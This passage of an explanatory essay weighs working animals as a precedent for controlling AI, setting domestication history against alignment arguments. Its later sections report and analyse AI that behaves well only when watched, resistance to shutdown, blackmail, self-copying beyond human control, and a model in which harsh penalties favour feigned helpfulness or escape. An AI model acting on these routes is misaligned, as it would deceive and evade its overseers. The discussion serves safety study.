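# Working animals as a precedent for controlling AI

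## Animals as tools with goals of their own

A working animal is one that people keep to perform a task, such as carrying, guarding, herding, detecting or fighting. People lived alongside dogs at least 15,800 years ago, and since then they have put horses, oxen, camels, elephants, pigeons and many other species to work. Unlike a plough or a cart, each of these animals is an agent, meaning that it pursues goals and chooses its actions based on what it perceives. A horse pulling a cart, for example, has its own preferences about where to go.

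Some writers on robots and artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore taken working animals as a precedent. *The New Breed* (Darling, 2022) proposes the history of people and animals as a guide to living with robots. *War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) describes horses as self-driving vehicles, pigeons as communications networks and elephants as lethal autonomous weapons, which casts doubt on the common claim that AI is the first technology to make its own decisions. Some people find the precedent reassuring because humans have kept strong and wilful animals in useful service for thousands of years. Others see it as a warning because that control often broke down, and a third group thinks AI is too different from any animal for the precedent to apply.

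### The horse that knew the road

The Mountain Laurel, a journal of mountain life, printed a local recollection of a man who used to drive a buckboard wagon up a steep road to a drinking house. He would come home hours later unconscious, with the reins wrapped around his wrist. The young horse knew the whole route and brought the wagon back undamaged.

The story is second-hand, and people tend to embellish stories like it. But people who worked with horses every day described much the same thing as routine. *The lessons I learned from Nellie*, a memoir in The Christian Science Monitor about a summer on a milk round, describes a mare that turned corners and stopped at every customer's house without spoken commands or a hand on the reins. She would crane her neck to watch for the milkman, then start off or wait for him to climb up, as needed. A dairy executive quoted in the Sun Journal had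 driven both a wagon and a truck and found the truck more tiring. He could tell his horse to meet him around the corner, and it would be there.

The mountain horse was pursuing a goal its driver had not given it, which was to reach its stable and feed at the bottom of the road. The driver benefited on the way home because he wanted to go there too, but on the way up he had to coax the horse along with the reins. The same caution applies to a more heroic case from 1894, which the magazine BUST retells from a newspaper of the time. Two armed men attacked a mail driver on the route from Ramsgate to Dover, and his horse bolted and galloped to the next mail stop, at Sandwich. BUST credits the horse with delivering the mail. A simpler explanation is that the horse was frightened and ran to a place it knew, pulling the cart with the mail in it.

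Nellie and the mountain horse had also adapted, meaning that each had changed its behaviour with experience until it could manage a road alone. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a human choosing each action, and it comes in degrees. The same horse had very little autonomy in heavy traffic under a sober driver and a great deal that night on the mountain.

Reproduction does not appear in the stories, but it matters as much. Horses breed whether or not people choose the parents. A buyer who wants a better horse has to start with its parents, so whoever chooses them has some control over what the next generation will be like.

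| | Goal-directedness | Adaptation | Autonomy | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Strong: food, company, the stable, escape from danger | Good: learns routes, signals and a driver's habits | Partial: a driver usually steers, but the horse can finish a familiar trip alone | Under close human control |
| War elephant | Strong: its own fears, rages and attachments | Good: learns commands and comes to know its handler | High: does the fighting itself while a rider directs it | Mostly outside human control |
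| Herding dog | Strong: an inborn urge to stalk and chase, which the shepherd puts to use | Very good: learns whistles, ground and flock | High: works far from the shepherd and fills in between commands | Under close human control |
| Messenger pigeon | Narrow: getting back to its home loft | Limited: learns the country around the loft on practice flights | Complete from the moment of release | Under close human control |

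These grades are rough judgements, and a shepherd or a pigeon fancier might dispute some of them, but the properties clearly vary separately. Nobody can steer a pigeon or call it back in flight, so in that sense it has more autonomy than any horse, yet its owner knows exactly where it will try to go. It carries messages only homeward, so somebody has to take it out first. The elephant is a harder case. ACOUP's *Collections*, a series of essays on military history, contrasts the war elephant, which is a combatant in its own right, with the horse, which in battle is mostly a conveyance. The elephant is also the only animal in the table whose breeding people did not manage.

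### From living instruments to living machines

The idea that a tool can be alive is old. In the *Politics*, Aristotle divided instruments into the lifeless, such as a ship's rudder, and the living, such as the lookout who helps the pilot. By living instruments he mainly meant human slaves, but he treated tame animals as similar and remarked that an ox does a slave's work in a poor man's household. He also thought that masters would need no slaves if they owned tools that worked by themselves, such as shuttles that could weave unaided.

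Historians of technology came to this idea much later. According to Envirotech, a group for scholars of technology and the environment, the historian Edmund Russell set off a long email discussion in 2001 by asking whether animals are technology. In a 2003 essay, Russell argued that historians had treated other species as fixed, even though people had been changing them all along. Such change requires variation (individuals differ in some trait), inheritance (offspring take after their parents) and selection (some individuals leave more offspring than others). Breeders select by choosing which animals mate, and if the trait they favor is heritable, the next generation has more of it.

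Much of this selection is unintended. Russell opens with the example of orchard insects in the American West. Growers sprayed their orchards, the few insects that could tolerate the poison survived and bred, and after some years the spray no longer worked. Deliberate breeding can also have unexpected results, because a trait is an improvement only in a particular setting. One breeder took up a featherless strain of chicken for hot, crowded sheds in the tropics, where ordinary birds were dying of heat, but the featherless birds fell into a stupor when they walked in the sun.

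Russell later expanded the argument into a book, *Evolutionary History*. Hamblin, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable Review of Evolutionary History*, stress how much people and other species shape each other's traits. Clay McShane and Joel Tarr had already made a similar case for one animal in *The Horse in the City* (2007), a history of the urban horse in the nineteenth century. In a passage that Midwestern Microhistory (2008) quotes, they argued that the century, which other scholars had described as the triumph of the steam engine, was also the triumph of the horse, and they called the animal "a flexible, evolving technology". They meant this literally, as city horses had a price from birth, their owners replaced them when something better came along, and even their manure and hides were sold.

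Brian Black (2008), reviewing *The Horse in the City*, admires the book but observes that it leaves aside what kind of life this was for a horse. "Living machine" describes an animal well in economic terms, as something with a purchase price, a feed bill and a date of obsolescence, but it doesn't account for Nellie craning her neck for the milkman. McShane and Tarr themselves, as Black quotes them, call the relation "a coevolution, not domination", which doesn't fit a machine. Both descriptions are needed because people designed, priced and replaced these animals as they did their other equipment, but also had to work with what each animal wanted.

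### Breeding, training and restraint

Selective breeding is one of three ways people control working animals. Breeders choose which animals reproduce so that a wanted trait becomes more common. Because this changes a population over generations, it can make the average foal calmer but can't improve the temper of a horse that has already been born.

Training changes an individual animal within its lifetime. The most common form is operant training, in which a trainer changes behaviour by rewarding or punishing what the animal does. A dog rewarded for dropping to the ground at a whistle will drop more readily next time. Some of the most useful learning takes hardly any deliberate effort. According to the Sun Journal, milk horses picked up their routes with little training. But offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, so every foal has to learn the route from the beginning.

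Physical restraints include bits, reins, fences, hobbles and chains. They control the animal's body without changing its goals, so they work only while somebody keeps them in place and they are stronger than the animal. The elephant's handler, or mahout, carried an iron hook, often with a spear-like point. According to ACOUP, the hook had to be so harsh because armies picked elephants for combativeness, which made them hard to control.

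People controlled most working animals in all three ways at once. The horse on the mountain came from stock bred for harness, had learned the road, and wore reins. The reins had no effect that night because the man holding them was unconscious.

The difference between breeding and the other two means is also the difference between domesticated and tame animals. A tame animal has individually learned to tolerate and obey people, whereas a domesticated one belongs to a population that generations of breeding under human control have changed genetically. An elephant from the forest that kneels for its mahout is tame, but its calf does not inherit this training. A free-living Nevada mustang comes from domesticated stock but may never have worn a bit. Usage varies (Russell's list of domesticated animals includes the elephant), but the distinction matters in practice. A keeper of tame animals has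 to win each one over separately, while a breeder of domesticated ones can hope to start from inborn docility, meaning low fear of people, low aggression towards them and readiness to be handled.

### Dogs, horses and elephants in order of date

Dogs were the first animals people domesticated. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports dog DNA from bones at Pınarbaşı in Türkiye, about 15,800 years old, and at Gough's Cave in England, about 14,300 years old. The oldest certain dog DNA until then was about 10,900 years old. Earlier researchers had used bones alone to classify specimens from Belgium, Czechia and the Altai Mountains as dogs, some of them more than 30,000 years old, but genomes later showed that these were extinct wolves. According to the University of Oxford's *Oldest genetic evidence for domestic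 dogs identified in Europe and Türkiye* (2026), the first dogs and the wolves around them probably had indistinguishable skeletons, and the archaeological record doesn't preserve behaviour.

Researchers still don't know when or where wolves became dogs, and Marsh and colleagues cite estimates from 135,000 to 15,000 years ago. *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (2026), a study of 216 sets of dog and wolf remains, describes the dog as the only domestic animal older than farming. Nobody can show what work these early dogs did. The Straits Times' *Oldest dog DNA suggests 16,000 years of human companionship* (2026) reports that Laurent Frantz, one of the researchers, reasoned that they must have had some role because feeding them would have taken a lot of resources. He speculated that the role was hunting or protection.

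Horses began working more than ten thousand years later, though researchers disagree about when. Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024), in *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*, compared 475 ancient horse genomes and dated human control over the breeding of the modern lineage to about 2200 BC. They inferred this from evidence that close relatives were mating and that horses were reproducing at a younger age. The lineage's numbers had fallen severely, beginning no earlier than about 2700 BC. It then spread across Eurasia and replaced nearly every local kind of horse.

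In *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026) accept the spread but date the beginning earlier. They argue that the genetic definition rests largely on changes at two places in the genome, one of which may have given horses stronger backs and more endurance, and the other a calmer temper around people. People were managing and milking horses long before those changes became common, and the paper argues that they were riding them too. Part of the evidence is wear on horses' teeth. At Botai, a settlement in Kazakhstan from about 3500 BC whose inhabitants lived almost entirely off horses, five of 19 measurable teeth had a worn facet of 3 to 6 millimetres on the front edge. Anthony and a colleague had earlier compared the teeth of bitted horses, including four that they had ridden for 150 hours each with bits made of rope and other organic material,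 with 177 teeth from horses that had never worn a bit. They found that facets of 3 millimetres or more were associated with bit use.

Five teeth are a small sample, and other archaeologists think the Botai animals were wild horses that hunters killed in large numbers. But Librado and colleagues also found shortened generations at Botai, in a lineage separate from that of modern horses, and they interpret them as a sign of local husbandry. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since one side calls "taming" what the other considers an early stage of domestication. On either account, people used corrals, and perhaps rope bits, many centuries before the calmer horse spread. Transport did not require horses, since oxen could have pulled the steppe herders' heavy wagons, as *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes* (2021) points out.

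Elephants never went through that last stage. People caught them wild, tamed them one at a time and used them in battle, including against Alexander at the Hydaspes in 326 BC. According to ACOUP, even captive elephants are never as domesticated as dogs or horses, so their handlers had to rely entirely on training and restraint.

### How an AI agent comes to work

Today's AI agents begin as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on internal numbers, often many billions of them. The developer first trains it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a method called gradient descent slightly adjusts all the numbers in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Over many such adjustments, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and much about how people behave. The developer then trains it further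 on examples of wanted conduct and on tasks such as fixing faulty code, where people or automatic checks score each attempt and gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage resembles operant training, though it changes the network's internal numbers directly. Nobody writes the resulting goals into the program line by line. Alignment is the match between what the system ends up pursuing and what its makers or society want. For deployment, the developer usually freezes the numbers, runs as many identical copies as customers will pay for, and connects them to tools such as a web browser or a command line. A user sets a task, and the agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours without anyone approving each step. The counterparts of the fence and the bit are limits on which files and websites the agent can reach, software that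 monitors its actions, and a person who can stop it.

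## The case that working animals are a good precedent

People who find the animal record reassuring argue that working with animals mostly went well, even though the animals didn't always obey, wanted different things from people and had no grasp of human morality. They reason that if breeding, training and restraint were enough for that, people can hope to manage AI too, since they have finer control over how it develops. Some base this view on what animals are like and others on how developers train AI systems, and some are much more optimistic than others.

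### Safe behaviour without moral understanding

People faced a version of the value alignment problem long before AI existed. Anyone who brought a dog into the house had to get it to follow rules about food, furniture and visitors that it could not understand. On this account, this was the original alignment problem, and domestication solved it. People bred animals whose temperament suited life among humans, and then trained each one not to do things like bite visitors.

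The philosophical version of the argument depends on the fact that nobody tried to make dogs moral beings. Moral agency here means the capacity to ask whether a rule is good, to follow it because it is, and to press for a change if it isn't. A morally competent agent merely adjusts its behaviour to rules that protect others, as a result of training, habit or coercion. A guide dog that stops at the kerb is morally competent in this sense, though it has no view on whether stopping is right.

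People also differ in their moral abilities, but only by degree. A child reasons less well about right and wrong than an adult but, unlike a dog, will grow up to help decide the rules. A society has "deep agential diversity" when its members differ in kind, for example in their capacity for morality, their vulnerability to harm, or whether they matter morally for their own sake. According to the argument, humans and AI agents differ in all three ways, because an AI agent has no welfare to protect.

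This leads to an objection to "moral machines", meaning AI agents that make moral decisions as people do. AI can't reach full moral agency, and a machine that applies moral rules is a competent agent that still needs somebody else to decide the rules. Under the domestication approach, humans set the rules and answer for the results, as animal owners do. The rules depend on the kind of agent, the people around it and the job. A dementia patient who relies on a care robot needs more protection than a factory with firm control over its machines. The more an agent decides for itself, the more cautious the rules should be. If nobody can make an agent safe at a reasonable cost, people shouldn't keep it, which is how they already treat dangerous animals.

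This argument dates from when language models were much weaker, and its premise that AI can't reflect on rules is now harder to take for granted. Francis Heylighen, a theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who is also reassured about AI, reports in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that recent chatbots handle difficult moral dilemmas well and seem to reason at the highest levels of a standard scale of moral development. This may be real reflection or a good imitation. Either way, the precedent needs only the weaker claim that competence is enough for safety. Evidence that competence without understanding fails in situations the trainer didn't foresee would undermine the precedent.

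### Partners with different abilities

Darling comes to a similar conclusion from robotics. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), an interview about *The New Breed*, she discusses two familiar stories about robots, the violent uprising and the machine that takes everyone's job. She thinks both come from comparing robots with people, although their intelligence is nothing like ours. Animals are a better comparison because people valued them for abilities that humans lack, such as the strength of an ox or the homing sense of a pigeon. The psychologist B. F. Skinner worked on using pigeons to steer missiles, and Darling suggests that the cancelled project could count as the first autonomous missile system.

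Darling advises building machines that supplement human skill instead of copying it. One of her examples is PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal that responds to touch and makes small sounds. Nursing homes use it with dementia patients where live animals aren't practical, and Darling says it has calmed distressed patients and lowered blood pressure. Many people worry that PARO will replace human carers, which Darling considers a misuse because it is a substitute for the therapy animal. She also recalls that when families began to keep dogs purely for company, some psychologists wrongly feared that the owners would form fewer human friendships.

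Darling accepts that robots and animals differ. For example, people can't dictate an email to an animal, and many animals balance better than most robots. She worries most that companies and politicians will choose to use the technology in ways that harm people.

Her argument is weakest where it assumes that machines have narrow skills. In 2021 she said that robots couldn't completely take over anyone's job, and she cited Elon Musk, who tried to automate his car factory, failed and conceded that humans were underrated. That assumption fits today's language models less well. Heylighen describes their answers as virtually indistinguishable from those of an intelligent person with deep and broad expertise. An ox couldn't do the farmer's job, so the farmer never had to decide whether to hand it over. People can still choose to use a general-purpose AI system only as a supplement, but its limits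 no longer require them to.

### Training as a kind of breeding

Alignment researchers are more concerned with how an AI system acquires its dispositions. A well-known argument for pessimism compares training with natural selection. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans use contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about superhuman AI.

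The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that natural selection is a weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding would be a better one. If somebody had been actively breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning readiness to be corrected, redirected or stopped, Christiano thinks they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole present range of human behaviour. He also finds it plausible that, if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it would break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

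He gives little argument for this, but some is easy to supply. A breeder can see docility and select for it directly. Nobody can observe in an animal how many descendants it will eventually have, so evolution could only favour traits that happened to go with having more. Evolution also didn't prepare humans for new conditions such as contraception, whereas an AI developer can prepare a system for new conditions, for example by training it on cases where the wanted goal and a similar one lead to different behaviour, or where nobody seems to be watching. People also often value their own marked traits. Altruistic people tend to want to be more altruistic, so friendly humans might work to stay friendly.

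Christiano's comparison depends heavily on the breeding being continuous. He expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rises, so good behaviour never has to survive a sudden large jump in intelligence. He also imagines breeders who are friendly, clever and careful, which is a demanding assumption to make about an industry. He calls his conclusion tentative, and he uses the comparison only to argue that failure isn't certain. In the same post he writes that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". He adds that, beyond some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so would preserve their influence.

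*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops the comparison in more detail. Breeders shape the environment their animals live in and decide what counts as success there. Developers do the same for a language model when they choose the text it learns from and the tasks they score it on. People selected dogs for behaving well in the places where dogs lived, not for having as many descendants as possible in any environment. It would therefore be odd to fault dogs for failing to maximise their descendants, and the post considers it equally odd to judge an AI system by whether it tries to maximise its reward. It is more useful to judge both by how well they behave towards people.

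The post also compares training with the way a human brain learns. Gradient descent turns out to share one feature with breeding and another with the brain:

| Process | What decides which behaviour succeeds | How change comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | Random variation, sorted over generations |
| Selective breeding | The breeder | Random variation, sorted over generations |
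| Human learning | Largely inborn triggers of pleasure and pain | Fine adjustments within one brain |
| Gradient descent | The developer | Fine adjustments to the network's internal numbers |

A developer can correct an existing network, whereas a breeder has to wait for a better animal to be born. Human learning is about as fine-grained as gradient descent, but nobody can choose what the brain rewards, and it often rewards cruelty or cheating.

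The post argues that networks have another advantage in what they can represent. A dog's genome contains no concept of what people would want from an ideal companion, so breeders have to select for cruder dispositions and hope that they add up to one. A large language model can describe such a companion in detail, and training can try to tie its behaviour to that concept. The post acknowledges that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Its example of success is models that recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and gently guide the user back towards reality. But models sometimes endorse the delusion instead. The post attributes this to the training target, because developers also train models to be enjoyable to talk to, and people enjoy agreement.

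The post also leaves open whether a dog's character would be safe in something much cleverer than people. Its example is a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, with the psychology of a dog. Such a system might love having an owner and decide to create better ones, who would play with it and care for it more deeply than humans ever could. While making a world for them, it might ignore the existing humans, forcibly change them or even kill them. Real dogs may be safe partly because they can't do any of this. The post's proposed remedy, which resembles Christiano's, is to raise intelligence and alignment together and stop often to check. The post also warns that narrow training can change a model's character sharply in ways that seldom happen in people, so experiments on actual models should count for more than any analogy.

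### Selection for usefulness

Dog breeders had to work against drives that wolves already had. An AI system has no wild ancestor, so its developers may have fewer such drives to remove. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in 2023 that AI will acquire them anyway through natural selection, because AI systems vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and companies keep the versions that do best. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and he expects it to favour AI systems that deceive and seek power.

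Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2024), accept that these conditions hold, but reply that the same conditions hold in dog breeding, where the result was often the reverse. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so meek dogs left more offspring. Which traits spread depends on who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. Evolution is less Darwinian when designers introduce variations on purpose, when one company borrows features from another's product, and above all when somebody with foresight chooses the survivors.

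Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so their domestication is incomplete at best. AI systems met this criterion when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people decided what to build and release, and GPT-4 wasn't producing GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with rivals. That judgement becomes less secure as people hand more of this work over to AI. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money, they would have gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could select AI systems for lethality, much as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

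Commercial competition complicates the comparison, because the market does much of the selecting and can produce results that nobody intended. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation and nuclear power, which they say became safer over the decades. Airlines that neglected safety lost passengers and faced lawsuits, and regulators tightened the rules for both industries. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is a harder case, because engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system can do harm in many ways and even its makers don't understand its inner workings well. But breeders also worked for millennia without knowing what a gene was, and they occasionally produced a poisonous potato variety.

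A dog can't learn which traits its breeder wants and fake them until it has mated, but a sufficiently aware AI system might do something similar. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI system would fake docility only if it already had selfish aims, so the faking can't explain where those aims came from. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument requires selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and stopping it, but Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it doesn't address deception that arises in some other way.

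Heylighen goes further, tracing wants to the need to survive. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and natural selection has equipped it with hunger, fear and, in many social species, a drive for rank. A language model does nothing to maintain itself. The data centre's staff and equipment keep it running, and Heylighen writes that if the power failed, the system would do nothing to restore it. Its goals come from its users. Since developers and customers keep whatever is useful to them, he expects AI to be submissive and its typical fault to be sycophancy, or slavishly pleasing the user. He considers this fault serious because some people have become psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their delusions.

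An AI system might still seek power even if it didn't evolve to. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and controls resources, so a capable agent might pursue both as a means to its goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums it up by saying that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Boudry and Friederich leave it outside the scope of their paper. Boudry later argued in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation, whereas Darwinian selection is proven to produce selfish creatures.

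Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence because no agent could search every possible plan for the one that best serves its goal. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows about 4 × 10^88 sequences. A language model avoids the search by continuing a text as human writers plausibly would, and in doing so it picks up their values. But this argument only rules out a perfect planner. Chess programs beat every human player without searching the whole game. An agent also doesn't need to compare every plan to see that it can't finish a task once somebody switches it off. Heylighen himself gives the example of an AI system that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss. He expects developers to prevent such obvious cases by training systems to refuse them, which makes safety depend on the training as well as on the absence of evolved drives.

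### What would have to be true

The reassuring view rests on factual claims, and evidence from animals or from AI systems could count against each of them.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Breeding for docility reliably produces docile animals | Breeding programmes whose animals stay dangerous, or become calm at a serious cost in other traits |
| Good behaviour from training lasts when conditions change | Well-trained animals or AI systems that misbehave in unfamiliar settings |
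| Competence without moral understanding is safe enough under human supervision | Working animals that did grave harm before a skilled handler could stop them |
| Selectors can tell real docility from pretence | AI systems that behave well only when they seem to be under observation |
| People keep deciding which AI systems to copy and develop further | AI systems that copy themselves or build successors without effective human approval |
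| Selection for usefulness doesn't bring a drive for power with it | AI systems that resist shutdown, or seize resources, in order to finish a task |

Not every supporter of this view needs all of these claims. Darling's advice to build machines that supplement people would still make sense if most of the claims were wrong. Boudry and Friederich's argument depends most on people keeping control of reproduction. Christiano's argument needs selectors who can tell real friendliness from feigned friendliness, because a breeder who is fooled will end up breeding for the ability to feign it.

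## The case that the animal record is a warning

Other people agree that training an AI system resembles breeding an animal, and find this alarming. Breeders have often got unwanted traits along with the ones they wanted, and handlers have lost control of strong animals at critical moments, as when war elephants turned on their own armies. These people think Christiano's example of humans bred to be friendly is a poor guide to AI, because breeding works less well than he supposes and AI developers are in a weaker position than any breeder.

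### Traits that nobody selects

Duncan Sabien replied to Christiano's argument in an online discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He endorses the book and works at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but he isn't a technical researcher and offered the reply as his own view, not the institute's.

His main example is the tiger's coat. Tigers hunt deer and other animals that can hardly tell orange from green, so an orange tiger is well hidden from them, though humans find it conspicuous. Natural selection acted only on what the prey could see, so any coat that looked like foliage to a deer would do. Tigers happened to end up with a bright orange one, which a deer would have no way of guessing.

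AI developers may be in the deer's position. They test a model for honesty or helpfulness and keep the versions that score well, but different motives could produce the same scores, as Christiano accepts for very capable systems. Similarly, children in a strict household can behave alike even though some take the rules to heart and others only want to avoid punishment, and their parents may not find out which are which until the children leave home.

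The examples of bulldogs and pugs are meant to show that the same thing happens when people do the selecting. Breeders couldn't get the dogs they wanted without the breathing trouble, even though they had a clear target and started from an animal whose body and drives were familiar. A dog's offspring also vary in fairly predictable ways, and a breeder can change them only so much in one generation. An AI developer has no such starting point and understands little of what goes on inside the network. Even *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, which defends the comparison with dogs, accepts that AI systems are strange and that nothing in history fully prepares people for them.

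The two examples don't support the argument equally well. Anyone near a pug can hear it struggling to breathe, so its breeders must have known about the problem. They carried on because they liked the look. The pug is better evidence that people will tolerate a known side effect than that they will miss a hidden one.

The tiger example has a weakness. Selection gave the tiger effective camouflage, and its odd colour made no difference to the hunt. By analogy, developers might get the good behaviour they train for, plus some unexpected but harmless quirks, such as chatbots making people use the word "delve" more often. The usual answer is that developers will fail to shape every trait that turns out to matter, but this leaves open which unwatched traits are dangerous. Sabien has suggested some candidates elsewhere. He says that MIRI warned for years about deception, hacking, unintended drives,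 and goals that match the intended one only under familiar conditions, and that such problems are now appearing in AI systems.

### How predictable training is

A critic in the same discussion, who also finds superintelligence terrifying, thought this was the wrong explanation of the danger. According to that explanation, nobody can know which model training will produce, because many different ones could pass the tests. But those models aren't equally likely. Many settings of a network's internal numbers produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours generally correspond to more settings than complicated ones, so gradient descent tends to find a simple pattern that fits the data. The number of possible models therefore proves little, and a pessimist has to show that the simplest pattern is a dangerous one.

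Some experiments suggest that training is more orderly than the tiger example implies. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that a continuous path of settings can link networks from separate training runs, and that performance stays good along the whole path. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data can organise what they learn so similarly that one can use another's internal representations without extra training. Neither result concerns motives, but both make it less plausible that a powerful AI's preferences would differ with every training run, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest they might.

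Developers also have far more control over the details of behavior than breeders do, because they can specify the response they want to each of billions of examples. For example, training has produced language models that write fluent English, which nobody could breed a dog to speak.

Sabien agreed that the preference for simple patterns is real, and it gave him a little hope and slightly lowered his confidence. But he didn't think it solved the problem, because developers don't know which examples would make safe motives the simplest fit. He thought the burden of proof was on those who claim to know.

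Image recognition gives some support to both sides. Changes that a person would hardly notice can make a network misidentify a picture. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that this often happens because the network relies on patterns that help identify the training images but mean nothing to people. The network had learned what was in its data, as the critic would expect. But the people who chose the data didn't know those patterns were there, which was Sabien's worry.

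The exchange ended without agreement, though the two sides were closer than they had first appeared. Nobody claimed to know how to align a superintelligence. The critic considered current language models fairly safe because they mostly reproduce patterns in human writing. He or she expected the danger to grow as developers rely more on rewards and on data that other AI systems generate too fast for people to check. One of Sabien's colleagues answered that most AI companies plan to build superintelligence this way. The critic agreed that it would matter greatly if the simplest patterns that training finds were far from human values, but wanted research showing that they were.

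### When the options widen

Another argument for pessimism is that breeding never tested the most dangerous moment, when the animal gains powerful new ways to get what it wants. Human tastes for rich food and sex served reproduction fairly well while there were few ways to satisfy them, but less well once technology added options such as artificial sweeteners and contraception. An AI assistant today also has few options, so being helpful may be the best way to satisfy its preferences, whatever they are. If it could run its own technology or overpower the people in charge, it would probably find better ways. No dog has ever gained its owner's powers, so the history of dogs doesn't show what would happen.

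This change is also hard to test for. Developers could increase an AI system's power gradually, but the system may behave well until it has enough power to rebel, like a disloyal general who is given one battalion at a time. They could instead stage a false opportunity to take over, but a capable system might find it too implausible to believe.

The argument assumes that the system's preferences are already somewhat wrong. A system that really wanted people to stay in charge wouldn't get what it wanted by overpowering them. Gradual tests also have some value, since a general who misuses one battalion has shown that he can't be trusted. But they can't prove that a general who behaves well with a battalion would do the same with an army.

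Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, raised a similar concern in 2025 when he compared AI to a cute tiger cub. He said the cub's owner should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. In the terms used here, the cub is at best tame. Its owner can control it mainly because it is small, and will lose that advantage as it grows.

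Comparing AI to a tiger cub leaves out selection, however. Nobody has bred tigers to be gentle, whereas developers train AI systems towards good behaviour from an early stage. People raise the same objection to comparisons with chimpanzees. A pessimist can answer that successful domestication took a long time and often remains incomplete. The cub's owner also knows what an adult tiger is like, while nobody yet knows what goals a much more capable AI system would have.

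### Penalties that favour pretence

Harsher selection isn't necessarily better. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to show how severe penalties can favour AI systems that only appear to help people. They don't argue from working animals, but they begin with an 1863 remark by Samuel Butler, who thought machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on "the lower animals".

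Each individual in the model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. Instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. Each instance can spend all its earnings on making more copies, or spend part of them on a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned, so alignment here means helpful conduct, whatever the motive. The lineage with the highest long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers the others.

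Dependence on humans doesn't by itself favour helping. If helpful instances make people richer, and people then support all AI systems alike, selfish lineages get the same support without giving anything up. Selection favours helping only if people treat the helpers better, for example by restoring them first after a failure that affects a whole lineage.

Suppose such failures occur in 2% of generations, helping reduces an instance's earnings by 10%, people recognise helpers perfectly, and no lineage can recover alone. If people offer no other reward, selection favours a lineage whose instances help 20% of the time (0.02 divided by 0.10). Once a lineage's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what humans provide, selection favours lineages whose instances never help.

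People also control AI more directly, by deciding which systems to deploy and copy. To study this, Lo and Zhao leave out failures and rewards, and assume that people penalize every instance they judge to be selfish. The penalty reduces the instance's growth by a fraction π, and each judgment is wrong with probability ε. Four types of AI compete. In the worked example, helping reduces growth by 10% (c = 0.10), looking helpful by 15% (d = 0.15), and escaping human control by 20% (e = 0.20), while 10% of judgments are wrong (ε = 0.10). The table gives each type's growth as a share of what a selfish instance would achieve without a penalty.

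| Type | What it does | Growth | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Spends everything on copying itself | 1 − (1 − ε)π | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | Really helps people | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Display | Stays selfish but pays to look helpful | 1 − d | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escape | Pays to copy itself outside human control | 1 − e | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

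Compliance, or real help, does better than open selfishness when 0.9(1 − 0.1π) > 1 − 0.9π, which requires a penalty π above about 0.123. It does better than display, or pretended help, when 0.9(1 − 0.1π) > 0.85, which requires π below about 0.556. Selection therefore favours compliance when the penalty is between these limits and display when it is higher. A harsher penalty lowers the payoff from compliance because the judges wrongly punish one compliant instance in ten, but it doesn't affect pretenders, who give up a fixed amount and always avoid the penalty.

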